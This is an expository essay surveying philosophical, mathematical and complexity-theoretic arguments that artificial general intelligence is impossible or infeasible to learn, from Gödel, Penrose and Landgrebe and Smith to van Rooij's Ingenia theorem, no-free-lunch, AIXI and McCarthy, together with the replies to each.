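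Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he expected a future theory joining quantum mechanics and gravity to explain it. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff later proposed that the process occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states this requires would last no more than about 10^-13 seconds in a warm brain, far too short to affect thought. Hameroff and his colleagues dispute his assumptions.

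In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid the objection about consistency. Suppose a mathematician learns that her own reasoning is the system F. Let F′ be everything she could prove with that extra information. She trusts her reasoning, so she believes that F′ proves only truths, and she concludes that the Gödel formula of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove this formula, even though it was supposed to contain everything she could prove. Penrose inferred that her reasoning was not F after all. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is her trust in her own reasoning. If she is certain that it never goes wrong, a contradiction follows even without assuming that she is a machine, so the contradiction is not evidence that she isn't one.

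Gödel himself concluded more cautiously, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that the mind can never solve. He believed the first, but his theorems do not prove either one.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would have less bearing on AGI than it seems. It concerns an ideal mathematician with unlimited time, but everything an actual person says or writes in a lifetime is finite, so a large enough lookup table could reproduce it. Lucas also accepted in 1961 that people might one day make something out of silicon that had a mind of its own. He would not have called it a machine, but it would still be what AGI researchers are trying to build.

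### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Some computer scientists have used Gödel's method to prove a narrower result. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define three properties of a system that may answer a question or abstain. The system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate. It is a *human-level reasoning* system if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to some case of a task, the system has at least some chance of solving that case too. They prove that no system has all three properties.

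Their main example is the task of checking whether a program always halts, meaning that it finishes on every input. Call the AI system A. It examines a program and answers "always halts", "does not always halt" or "don't know". Panigrahy and Sharan write a program, here called D, that takes as input a program P and a record T, which is supposed to be the log of A examining P. D then works in two steps:

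1. D checks whether T is a genuine log of A examining P and ends with the verdict "always halts". If not, D stops.
2. If so, D runs P on the input (P, T) and then gives a different output from the one P gave.

If A is accurate, D always halts. The first step is only a check, and D reaches the second only when A has given the answer that P always halts, which must then be true. But A can never give the answer that D always halts. If it did, there would be a genuine log of that answer, and someone could give D the pair made up of D and the log. D would then have to run itself on that pair and give a different output from its own, which is impossible. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove in a few lines that D always halts, but A can never give that answer.

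The human proof depends on assuming that A is accurate. Someone who does not trust A has no proof, even if A is perfect. So Panigrahy and Sharan do not make Lucas and Penrose's claim that people can outdo every machine.

All three definitions are very strict. One false answer in a trillion makes a system inaccurate, and one unsolved case, however strange, puts it below human-level reasoning. The proof also applies to any system that someone could write as a program. If a mathematician's reasoning could be written that way, and she never made a mistake and her colleagues trusted her completely, they could solve a case that she could not. By these definitions, she would not reason at human level either. An ordinary able adult makes mistakes, and a machine with the same range of abilities could make them too.

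A version of the result also holds for some systems that can err. Panigrahy and Sharan consider calibrated systems, whose probability of giving a verdict must be within 0.25 of the probability that the verdict is true. An ordinary program either halts on an input or doesn't, so any correct verdict the system ever gives must come up at least 75 per cent of the time, and a wrong one at most 25 per cent. For every calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains. This standard is still demanding because it applies to every single program, whereas calibration in the usual sense is judged over many cases together. A weather forecaster, for example, is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 70 per cent chance.

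The theorem also has a version with finite time limits. For any time limit T, there is a search problem that an accurate system cannot settle in much less than T steps, although people who trust the system can settle it with a short proof of fixed length. Its designers can train a successor to solve that problem, but the successor will have a similar problem of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that these are worst cases and that the system may still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The result implies that no machine can both solve every problem people can and be rightly treated as infallible, but human-level intelligence does not require infallibility.

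### The claim that nobody can model a mind

A different case for impossibility accepts that people are physical and fallible. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith published it as a book in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue as follows:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
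2. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

They use "impossible" to mean mathematically impossible, not just beyond today's technology. They liken the obstacle to the one that prevents any program from deciding whether every other program will halt, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They think even a crow's general intelligence is out of reach. A complex system, in their sense, exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes as it develops, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. Faster computers would make no difference, in their view, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has obtained.

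*Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith's latest statement of the case (2026), makes it more formal by basing it on the idea of ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one case equals the average over many cases at one moment. Rolling a fair die is ergodic because one person who rolls it 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll it once each.

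Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But over many rounds, a single player wins about as often as she loses. One win and one loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or by √0.9 ≈ 0.949 a round, so she typically loses about 5 per cent a round.

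| Rounds played, starting with 100 | Average wealth of all players | Wealth of a player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110.25 | 90 |
| 10 | 163 | 59 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 |

A player needs at least 56 wins in 100 rounds to finish ahead, and only about 14 per cent of players manage it. A few players win enormous amounts, which keeps the average high, so the average is a poor predictor of any one player's result.

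Statistical theory implies that a machine-learning network with a low average error on its training examples will have a similarly low error on new cases, provided that these come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are not ergodic, so the cases met in use will always differ from any sample collected beforehand, a difference called distribution shift. If so, low error in training doesn't guarantee low error in use, and they conclude that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence.

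This argument has two gaps. The first is that a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it for ever. The tosses will average 90 or 10 per cent heads, never the 50 per cent found across many such draws, so the process is not ergodic. Yet ten tosses are nearly always enough to tell which coin it is. The gamble is also fully predictable in the sense that matters for a learner, since its rule never changes. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such simple cases do not carry over to real complex systems, which they say lack recurrent patterns. But then their argument depends on the absence of stable patterns, which they have to establish separately.

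The second gap is that a system can lack a guarantee of success without being bound to fail. People lose such guarantees under distribution shift too. A doctor who moves to another country meets diseases in different proportions and sometimes misjudges them, but most of what she knows still applies. Researchers have to measure how well a trained network copes with unfamiliar cases. Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the benchmark scores that others cite as evidence, but they concede that flawed tests do not prove their own thesis.

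### What a network or a computer could represent

Supporters of AGI often appeal to the universal approximation theorem, a 1989 result about neural networks. The theorem shows that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded range of inputs to within any chosen error. The network must have enough units, and the simple function that each unit applies must not be a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person has experienced to what the person does next, some network can approximate it to within any chosen error.

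Landgrebe and Smith give three answers to the argument from the universal approximation theorem. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a finite set of examples will find them. It covers fixed functions on bounded ranges, while natural systems have open and shifting ranges. It also assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, and they deny that there is one.

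The first answer is correct and important, and the theorem also doesn't settle whether the network would be impossibly large. The last two answers are weaker. The right reply in a conversation changes as the conversation goes on, but it can still be a fixed function of everything said so far, as it is in the table of every conversation. Much of what looks like a changing rule can be treated as a fixed rule with a longer input.

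The other theoretical reply to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. The Church-Turing thesis of the 1930s is that a computer can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer using finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum systems perfectly in his strict sense, so he described a quantum computer that could. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, some computer could simulate it.

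Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is an unproved conjecture. They add that a simulation needs the equations and the starting state. For a brain, that means some 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information, and nobody can measure all this. Even a perfect simulation of one brain, they argue, would follow only one of the many courses its life might have taken, and would not predict an open environment.

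The point about measurement is strong against any plan to copy a brain particle by particle. The last objection sets a higher standard than AGI requires. Every actual person follows a single course through life and cannot predict an open environment either, so a simulation that did as well as one able adult would be enough. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that everything in the mind is physical, and they do not claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable once someone had the equations and the starting state. They write that simulation in principle is compatible with their claim that the models are unobtainable in practice. Their case is therefore that the necessary theory is missing and that nobody will ever find it, which is a weaker claim than that general intelligence is impossible for any machine.

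### Whether a builder needs a model

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, disputes that added claim. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he separates two meanings of "cannot". The "epistemic" sense is that mathematicians currently know no method for fully modelling complex systems, and the "logical" sense is that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first, often with hedges such as "any known type" of model. They offer nothing comparable to Turing's proof about halting programs, which showed that assuming a general method for deciding whether a program halts leads to a contradiction.

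Landgrebe and Smith argue in their defence that the missing mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton might have said the same about calculus. A textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith themselves rely on describes these systems as algorithmic and denies that they are beyond understanding.

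He also questions whether AGI needs a full model of the brain. He distinguishes emulation, which copies how a system does something, from simulation, which copies only what it achieves. Human abilities cover a range, and a machine only has to perform within that range, by any method. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but a car that causes fewer serious accidents than human drivers would already be an improvement. People also get by with partial knowledge, and a model that left nothing out would have too much detail to be usable. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to showing that no ladder reaches the moon without considering rockets, since it rules out one method and overlooks others.

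Landgrebe and Smith could answer that an approximate model of a complex system soon goes wrong, since its errors grow exponentially. Such errors do make weather forecasts nearly useless beyond about two weeks. But forecasters start again every few hours from new measurements, and a cyclist stays upright by making constant small corrections, without predicting every gust of wind. An agent that can keep observing the world likewise needs a model that stays accurate enough only until its next observation.

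The good regulator theorem from control theory appears to support them, but it applies only to optimal control, as Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Impossibility Results in AI*. According to the theorem, the simplest of the best possible controllers of a system must behave like a model of that system. A controller that is merely good enough may not need to, just as a thermostat keeps a room comfortable without representing how air moves around the furniture. The theorem also concerns only the controller, whose builder may have no model at all.

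It is possible to make something without a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Evolution produced human brains by keeping the variants that survived and reproduced, with no model of a brain at any stage. Breeders produced sheepdogs long before anyone knew about genes. Engineers built steam engines without being able to calculate the turbulent flows inside them, as Rapaport notes.

Evolution took billions of years and vast numbers of organisms to produce human intelligence, so this example proves only that such intelligence can arise, not whether people have the resources to repeat the process. Evolution also worked with living cells, not programs. Landgrebe and Smith regard a trained network as a mathematical model in its own right, which an optimisation procedure extracts from data without anyone writing the equations. On that view, training avoids the need for a theory of the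 brain but still needs suitable examples, and they insist that nobody can collect a representative sample of human behaviour. The dispute is then about how much a program can learn from the data people can give it, which is a narrower question than whether mathematics can describe minds at all.

### Uses that nobody can list

Some biologists and cognitive scientists trace the barrier to the difference between living things and computers. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), by Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, begins with affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door, and someone who ties it to a stick can spear fish with it. Such uses have no definite number or natural order, and nobody can deduce the next one from those already known, so the paper concludes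 that no algorithm can list them. It argues that an algorithm can only work within possibilities that someone has defined in advance, while general intelligence depends on finding new ones, and that AGI is therefore impossible as long as AI consists of algorithms.

In their account, organisms can find new uses because they have a stake in the outcome. A bacterium makes and repairs its own parts and dies if it stops, so sugar matters to it without a programmer having to specify that. Jaeger and four colleagues developed the point in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). They argue that before anyone can solve a problem by following rules, someone has to decide what the problem is and which features of the world are relevant to it. They hold that this step is not a computation and comes from the organism's effort to stay alive.

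The problem with the screwdriver argument is that nobody needs a complete list of a screwdriver's uses to find a new one. A robot that has to open a tin of paint can look for something thin, stiff and long enough to act as a lever. It may choose a screwdriver, a spoon or a door key without having stored "opens tins" as a use for any of them. It needs some knowledge of shapes and materials and a way to test whether an object will do the job, and a program can have both.

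The open-ended number of uses also does not put any of them beyond a program's reach. A program that printed every text of up to 1,000 characters would include every use that a person can explain at that length, along with a great deal of nonsense. Picking out the few good ideas in a reasonable time is hard, but this is the same difficulty Fodor raised about relevant beliefs, and it does not prove impossibility in either case.

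The argument about self-maintenance explains where an organism's goals come from, but a machine can get its goals from people. A person who asks for a way to open the tin supplies the goal, and the machine only has to find the means. Jaeger and his colleagues would answer that much human work consists of noticing what needs doing before anyone asks. That is fair, but to rule out all machines, they would still have to show that only something that builds and repairs itself can learn to notice what needs doing.

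Psychologists have a standard test of how well people find new uses for familiar things. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave it to 256 people and three chatbots, asking for creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, although the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. People have written about these objects at length, and the chatbots only had to describe a use, not carry it out. But they produced uses that no programmer had listed for them.

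## The case that general intelligence cannot feasibly be learned from data

Developers hope to get a program with human-level intelligence by training a network on examples of what people do. Such a program may exist, but training cannot feasibly produce it if every method of learning from examples needs an astronomical amount of time or data.

A function can be easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, gives cryptographic functions as an example. An encryption program uses a secret key to scramble a message in a fraction of a second. An eavesdropper who has a million messages in both plain and scrambled form has enough information to determine the key in principle, but may still be unable to predict how the next message will be scrambled. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and for a good cipher nobody knows a method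 much faster than trying them all. Some researchers think learning human behaviour from examples poses a similar problem.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claims to have proved that general intelligence cannot feasibly be learned from data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A suitable program is also sure to exist, because van Rooij and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation.

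Each example is a pair made up of a situation s, written as n binary digits, and something a person might do in it. The distribution D determines how often each pair occurs. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn at random from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random choice would be human-like. If there are eight possible behaviours and two of them are human-like in each situation, a random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time. A has to beat this by ε(n), which can be very small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 100 and d = 2, a success rate of 25.01 per cent is enough.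 The learning method only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n), which can be just as small, so it can fail nearly every time.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their main result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that the problem is intractable even with such a low standard for success.

### How the proof works

The proof relies on a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which has nothing to do with people. Someone receives a source of examples, each consisting of n binary digits, x, and a single digit, y. They also receive a number k and a promise that one of two statements is true:

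- **Perfect:** a fast program of size k or less always works out y from x.
- **Chance:** no program of size k or less, however slow, gets y right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With c = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the extra term is 1/2^100, or about 8 × 10^-31, so in practice the best program does no better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which statement is true. A 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this task is NP-hard, even though the cases are so different that it looks easy.

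Suppose someone had a fast learning method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. They treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K equal to k. One of the two possible behaviours is correct, so random choice succeeds half the time.
2. They run the learning method many times and keep each program it produces. If each run has a 1 per cent chance of success, 500 runs will include a success more than 99 per cent of the time.
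3. They test each program on fresh examples. A million examples usually measure its success rate to within about 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to tell 51 per cent from 50.
4. They answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats chance, and "chance" otherwise.

If a perfect program exists, the learning method will sometimes find one that beats chance. If none exists, no program of the permitted size can beat chance by a detectable amount, so none will pass the test. The whole procedure takes polynomial time, so it would solve an NP-hard problem quickly. If P ≠ NP, and programs that make random choices can't solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time either, then the fast learning method cannot exist.

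Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which deviates from human behaviour in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They extend this to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also do not think engineers could build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and combine the pieces would also be a fast way to make the whole. They add that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a feasible procedure for reaching it, which their theorem rules out.

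They still think computer science can help psychologists, for example by showing which theories of the mind would require an impossible amount of calculation. Two years later, two of them developed this advice for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026). They criticise AI researchers for confusing their products with theories of cognition, or even with minds, and recommend studying the scope and limits of computational models. Van Rooij told her university, Radboud, that scientists cannot rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

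### Whether the theorem is about people

The symbol D has two meanings in this argument, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. In Ingenia's problem, D describes how people behave. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the examples can come from any source that a program can sample in polynomial time. A learning method might work on human behaviour and fail on these artificial sources. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

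The proof does work if the learning method has to succeed on every such source, as its appendix requires. But AI-by-Learning is then the problem of learning any efficiently computable function from examples, and computer scientists have long known that some of these functions are infeasible to learn. To reach a conclusion about AGI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

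Guerzhoy shows the problem by applying the proof to image classification. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels such as "cat", every step stays the same, and the conclusion is that no feasible method can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, yet a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. The argument would also rule out learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is trivial to learn.

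Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, speakers mostly follow a grammar, and the scenes people look at have regular patterns. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and colleagues stress that a program must be able to sample the distribution in polynomial time. He replies that many sources unlike human behaviour also meet this requirement, including streams of ungrammatical text and the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse.

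A defender of the theorem could answer that people can follow any procedure, including a cryptographic one, so their behaviour contains hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary procedures in their heads, because their working memory is small. They use pen and paper, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps may have a much easier task. Many of the complicated procedures people follow also exist as computer code, which a learner could find in its data. Hiding something essential, such as the secret key to a code, can make part of the data unlearnable, but another person could not predict the output either, so a human-level machine would not need to.

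To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, because mathematicians cannot prove anything about the distribution of human behaviour without a definition. The repaired proof would also have to allow for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning system. For example, a convolutional network checks for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. This bias suits photographs. Another might suit human behaviour in general, though Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has found one and perhaps nobody will.

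Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem, since they gave Ingenia perfect data and an easy target. Guerzhoy answers that they also made the problem harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution, and that the result therefore does not bound the difficulty of anything engineers have to do. He does not claim to have shown that human behaviour can feasibly be learned, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

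His objection defeats the theorem as an argument about AGI, and the performance of language models is further evidence against that argument. At each step a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words and parts of words, so a random choice would rarely match what a human writer put next. Trained models match it far more often, even in passages they have not seen. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that human language is so difficult that no feasible method can learn to do even slightly better than chance. It doesn't refute a theorem about how the required resources grow, though, and van Rooij and colleagues cite rigorous tests in which AI systems behaved quite unlike people.

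### Worst cases and typical cases

The same mistake is easy to make with any proof of NP-hardness, because such proofs are about a problem's worst cases. Guerzhoy's example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables meets every condition in a list. One condition might be "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". SAT is NP-complete, but a program can solve it quickly if every condition mentions only two variables. The condition "a is true, or b is true" means that if a is false, b must be true. One choice therefore forces another, and the program only has to follow these chains and look for a contradiction.

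Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a neural network with just two hidden units and one output unit, each giving only a yes or a no, can classify a given set of examples correctly. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026), in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, list this result among the formal barriers that made early AI fragile, but warn that it does not make every network hard to train in practice.

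Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of weights. They avoid the hard problem that Blum and Rivest studied by using networks much larger than the task requires, using units whose output changes gradually, and accepting a few errors. The resulting problem is easier, and solving it is nearly as useful.

Some problems are hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case, and modern cryptography depends on them. A cipher would be useless if only one key in a billion were hard to find. Showing that AGI is infeasible to learn would require evidence that human behaviour is hard to learn in typical cases. Children are evidence against the idea that this is so, since they learn human behaviour in a few years, although they start with brains that evolution has already shaped.

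### No free lunch

A different theorem, called the no-free-lunch theorem, seems to rule out general learning however much computing power is available. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s that if every possible function is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen. The theorem is simple enough to check by hand for functions with two binary inputs and one binary output.

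There are four inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), and each can give 0 or 1, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible functions. Suppose a learner sees the outputs for 00, 01 and 10 and has to guess the output for 11.

| Outputs for 00, 01 and 10 | The function if 11 gives 0 | The function if 11 gives 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Always 0 | 1 only if both inputs are 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 only for 10 | Copies the first input |
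| 0, 1, 0 | 1 only for 01 | Copies the second input |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 if the inputs differ | 1 if either input is 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 only for 00 | 1 if the inputs match |
| 1, 0, 1 | Reverses the second input | 0 only for 01 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Reverses the first input | 0 only for 10 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 only for 11 | Always 1 |

The outputs the learner sees always leave two possible functions, which give different outputs for the input 11. Any guess is right for one and wrong for the other, so every method is right for 8 of the 16 functions. A method that guesses the more common output does no better than one that guesses the less common output.

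The result changes if some functions never occur. If the world contains only the six functions that ignore at least one input, these are always 0, always 1, and the four that copy or reverse a single input. Each is in a different row of the table, so a learner that expects such functions guesses correctly for all six, while guessing the more common output is right for only two. The first learner is still right for only 8 of all 16 functions, but the ten outside this set never occur.

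Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that the real world is restricted in a similar way. If all data sets were equally likely, nearly all would look like random noise, and no program could compress them much. Fewer than one binary string in a million can be shortened by 21 digits or more, because there are too few short descriptions for all the strings. Real data are highly compressible, which means they contain regularities. Goldblum and colleagues found that neural networks are also biased toward simple patterns. Even a language model with random weights tends to produce simple sequences, and networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated subjects.

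This answers the no-free-lunch theorem, since its assumption that every function is equally likely is false of our world, but it does not show that a learner can find every regularity. A pseudorandom generator expands a short key into a long stream of digits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The stream is compressible in theory, because the generator and the key describe it completely, but a learner without the key cannot tell it from noise. Zhao reports that Jiang and colleagues have formalised the difference between the structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data and the part that looks random to it. They found far more extractable structure in language than in images with comparable computing power.

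Zhao argues that what can be learned depends mostly on the feedback a task provides. Computer code is well suited to learning because a compiler detects a misplaced bracket at once and often identifies the line. A learner does much worse when the target shifts in response to what it learns, as when people try to game a ranking system. On this view, learning could work well for some human tasks and badly for others, and no single theorem about all data would settle whether general intelligence can feasibly be learned.

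### General over what range of tasks

If no learner does well on every task, "general" has to mean general over some range of tasks. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim to have built AGI has no definite meaning unless it specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and limits on computing, data and time. A system required to solve every problem would have to solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Any narrower requirement depends on which problems it includes.

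Majumdar also rejects "human-level" as a definition. People differ widely in their abilities, education and tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to count. People are also far from general in any formal sense, since they fail at large sums that a pocket calculator can do. He calls the phrase a sociological comparison. That is a fair description, but a comparison with the work able adults do is still useful, just as "fluent in French" is useful without an exact list of sentences. The comparison leaves room for dispute about machines that can do most of this work but not all.

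Majumdar also finds that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as AGI. This is partly because the definition uses a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 99 per cent of tasks and a system scores exactly that. If one task in a thousand changes from a kind the system always gets right to a kind it always fails, its score drops to 98.9 per cent and it no longer qualifies, though it is almost as useful as before. Performance can fall much further when tasks that look alike differ greatly in difficulty, for example if rewording a question is enough to make the system fail. Researchers have to test how often this happens.

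### An ideal learner that nobody can run

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a definition of ideal intelligence that covers every environment a program could generate. His imaginary agent, AIXI, repeatedly acts, observes what happens and receives a numerical reward. It considers every program that would have produced all its observations so far, given its actions, and weights each by 2^-L, where L is the program's length in binary digits. If only two programs fit the observations, one 10 digits long and the other 13, the shorter gets eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it an 89 per cent probability of being right. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

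AIXI's method of prediction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, needs little data. Suppose a program L binary digits long generates an endless binary sequence. Solomonoff's predictor gives that program an initial weight of at least 2^-L, so the probability it assigns to the sequence never falls below 2^-L. Whenever it guesses a digit wrongly, it has given the true digit a probability of at most a half, which cuts the probability of the sequence at least in half. It can therefore make at most L wrong guesses, or 1,000 for a 1,000-digit program, however long the sequence continues.

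No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine which programs fit the observations. Some programs run forever without producing the next digit, and no procedure can identify all of them. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to length l and runs each for at most t steps. It needs about t × 2^l steps per decision. Even for programs of 100 binary digits, about the length of a dozen typed characters, that is more than 10^30 × t steps.

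Solomonoff's predictor, then, is limited by computation rather than by a shortage of examples. A practical learner has to give up some generality and search a smaller set of possibilities. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues built a rough approximation of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without knowing the rules beforehand. These games are far from the full range of adult work, but the result shows that a definition nobody can compute exactly may still have useful approximations.

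AIXI also has an inductive bias, and even this ideal learner needs one that suits its world. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a strange enough language can make bizarre possibilities look simple. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language can leave AIXI stuck repeating one course of action because it expects disaster if it tries anything else.

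### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Solomonoff's predictor has a simple definition but is not computable. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no computable predictor can be both simple and powerful. In his proof, a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and the complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program for it.

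For a given predictor, the proof constructs a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. A program for this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

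Such predictors exist for every n. Only finitely many programs have n digits or fewer, so a predictor could store a list of those that produce endless sequences and use the first one that matches the digits so far to predict the next digit. Each time a program gets a digit wrong, the predictor moves to the next match on the list, and eventually it settles on one that is never wrong. Compiling the list would be hopeless in practice, since no general procedure can determine which programs belong on it.

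Legg's second result is that mathematicians cannot prove how powerful the strongest predictors are. Suppose a sound system of axioms could prove, for some very large n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n. A short program could then search through all the proofs in order until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. That program would be a short description of a predictor that has no short description, which is a contradiction. If the axioms and the search program together take 10,000 digits, the limit on n is not far above 10,000, or about half a page of text. Powerful predictors exist beyond that limit, but no proof from those axioms can identify one.

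Neither result is much of an obstacle to a learner suited to this world. A large neural network stores many billions of digits in its weights, so it is already complex. A fairly short training program extracted most of that complexity from data, much as Turing had hoped to educate a simple child machine, so the developers didn't have to write it themselves. A useful predictor also doesn't have to learn the sequence constructed to defeat it, or every other sequence of similar complexity.

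Majumdar reaches the related conclusion that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it qualifies as AGI. Developers may still prove some useful facts about a particular system, but they will mostly have to test it to learn how well it does the range of work people do.

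## The case that a theory is missing but can be found

Many researchers accept that a machine could have general intelligence, and could learn it from a feasible amount of experience, but think nobody yet knows how to build such a machine. In their view, the barrier is a missing theory, and spending more on known methods will not supply it.

### McCarthy's 5 or 500 years

John McCarthy was sure that people would eventually build human-level machines. His estimate of when, in slides for a talk, was "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" (McCarthy, 2004). He did not think that computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written facts in Cyc or bigger neural networks would be enough. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) reported that most AI researchers also thought new fundamental ideas were needed. He himself thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, if only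 people had known how to program them.

McCarthy's test for a missing idea was whether people did a task better than computers, or computers needed far more calculation to match them. In either case, he argued, the programmers did not understand how to do the task efficiently. His main example was the board game Go. People divide a position into separate battles, analyse each one and then consider how they affect each other. Programs could not do this and played badly, which McCarthy called a "scandalous weakness".

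In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. This partly supports McCarthy, because AlphaGo combined search with neural networks in a new way. But nobody had to give it a theory of separate battles, and it used far more computing power than McCarthy thought necessary.

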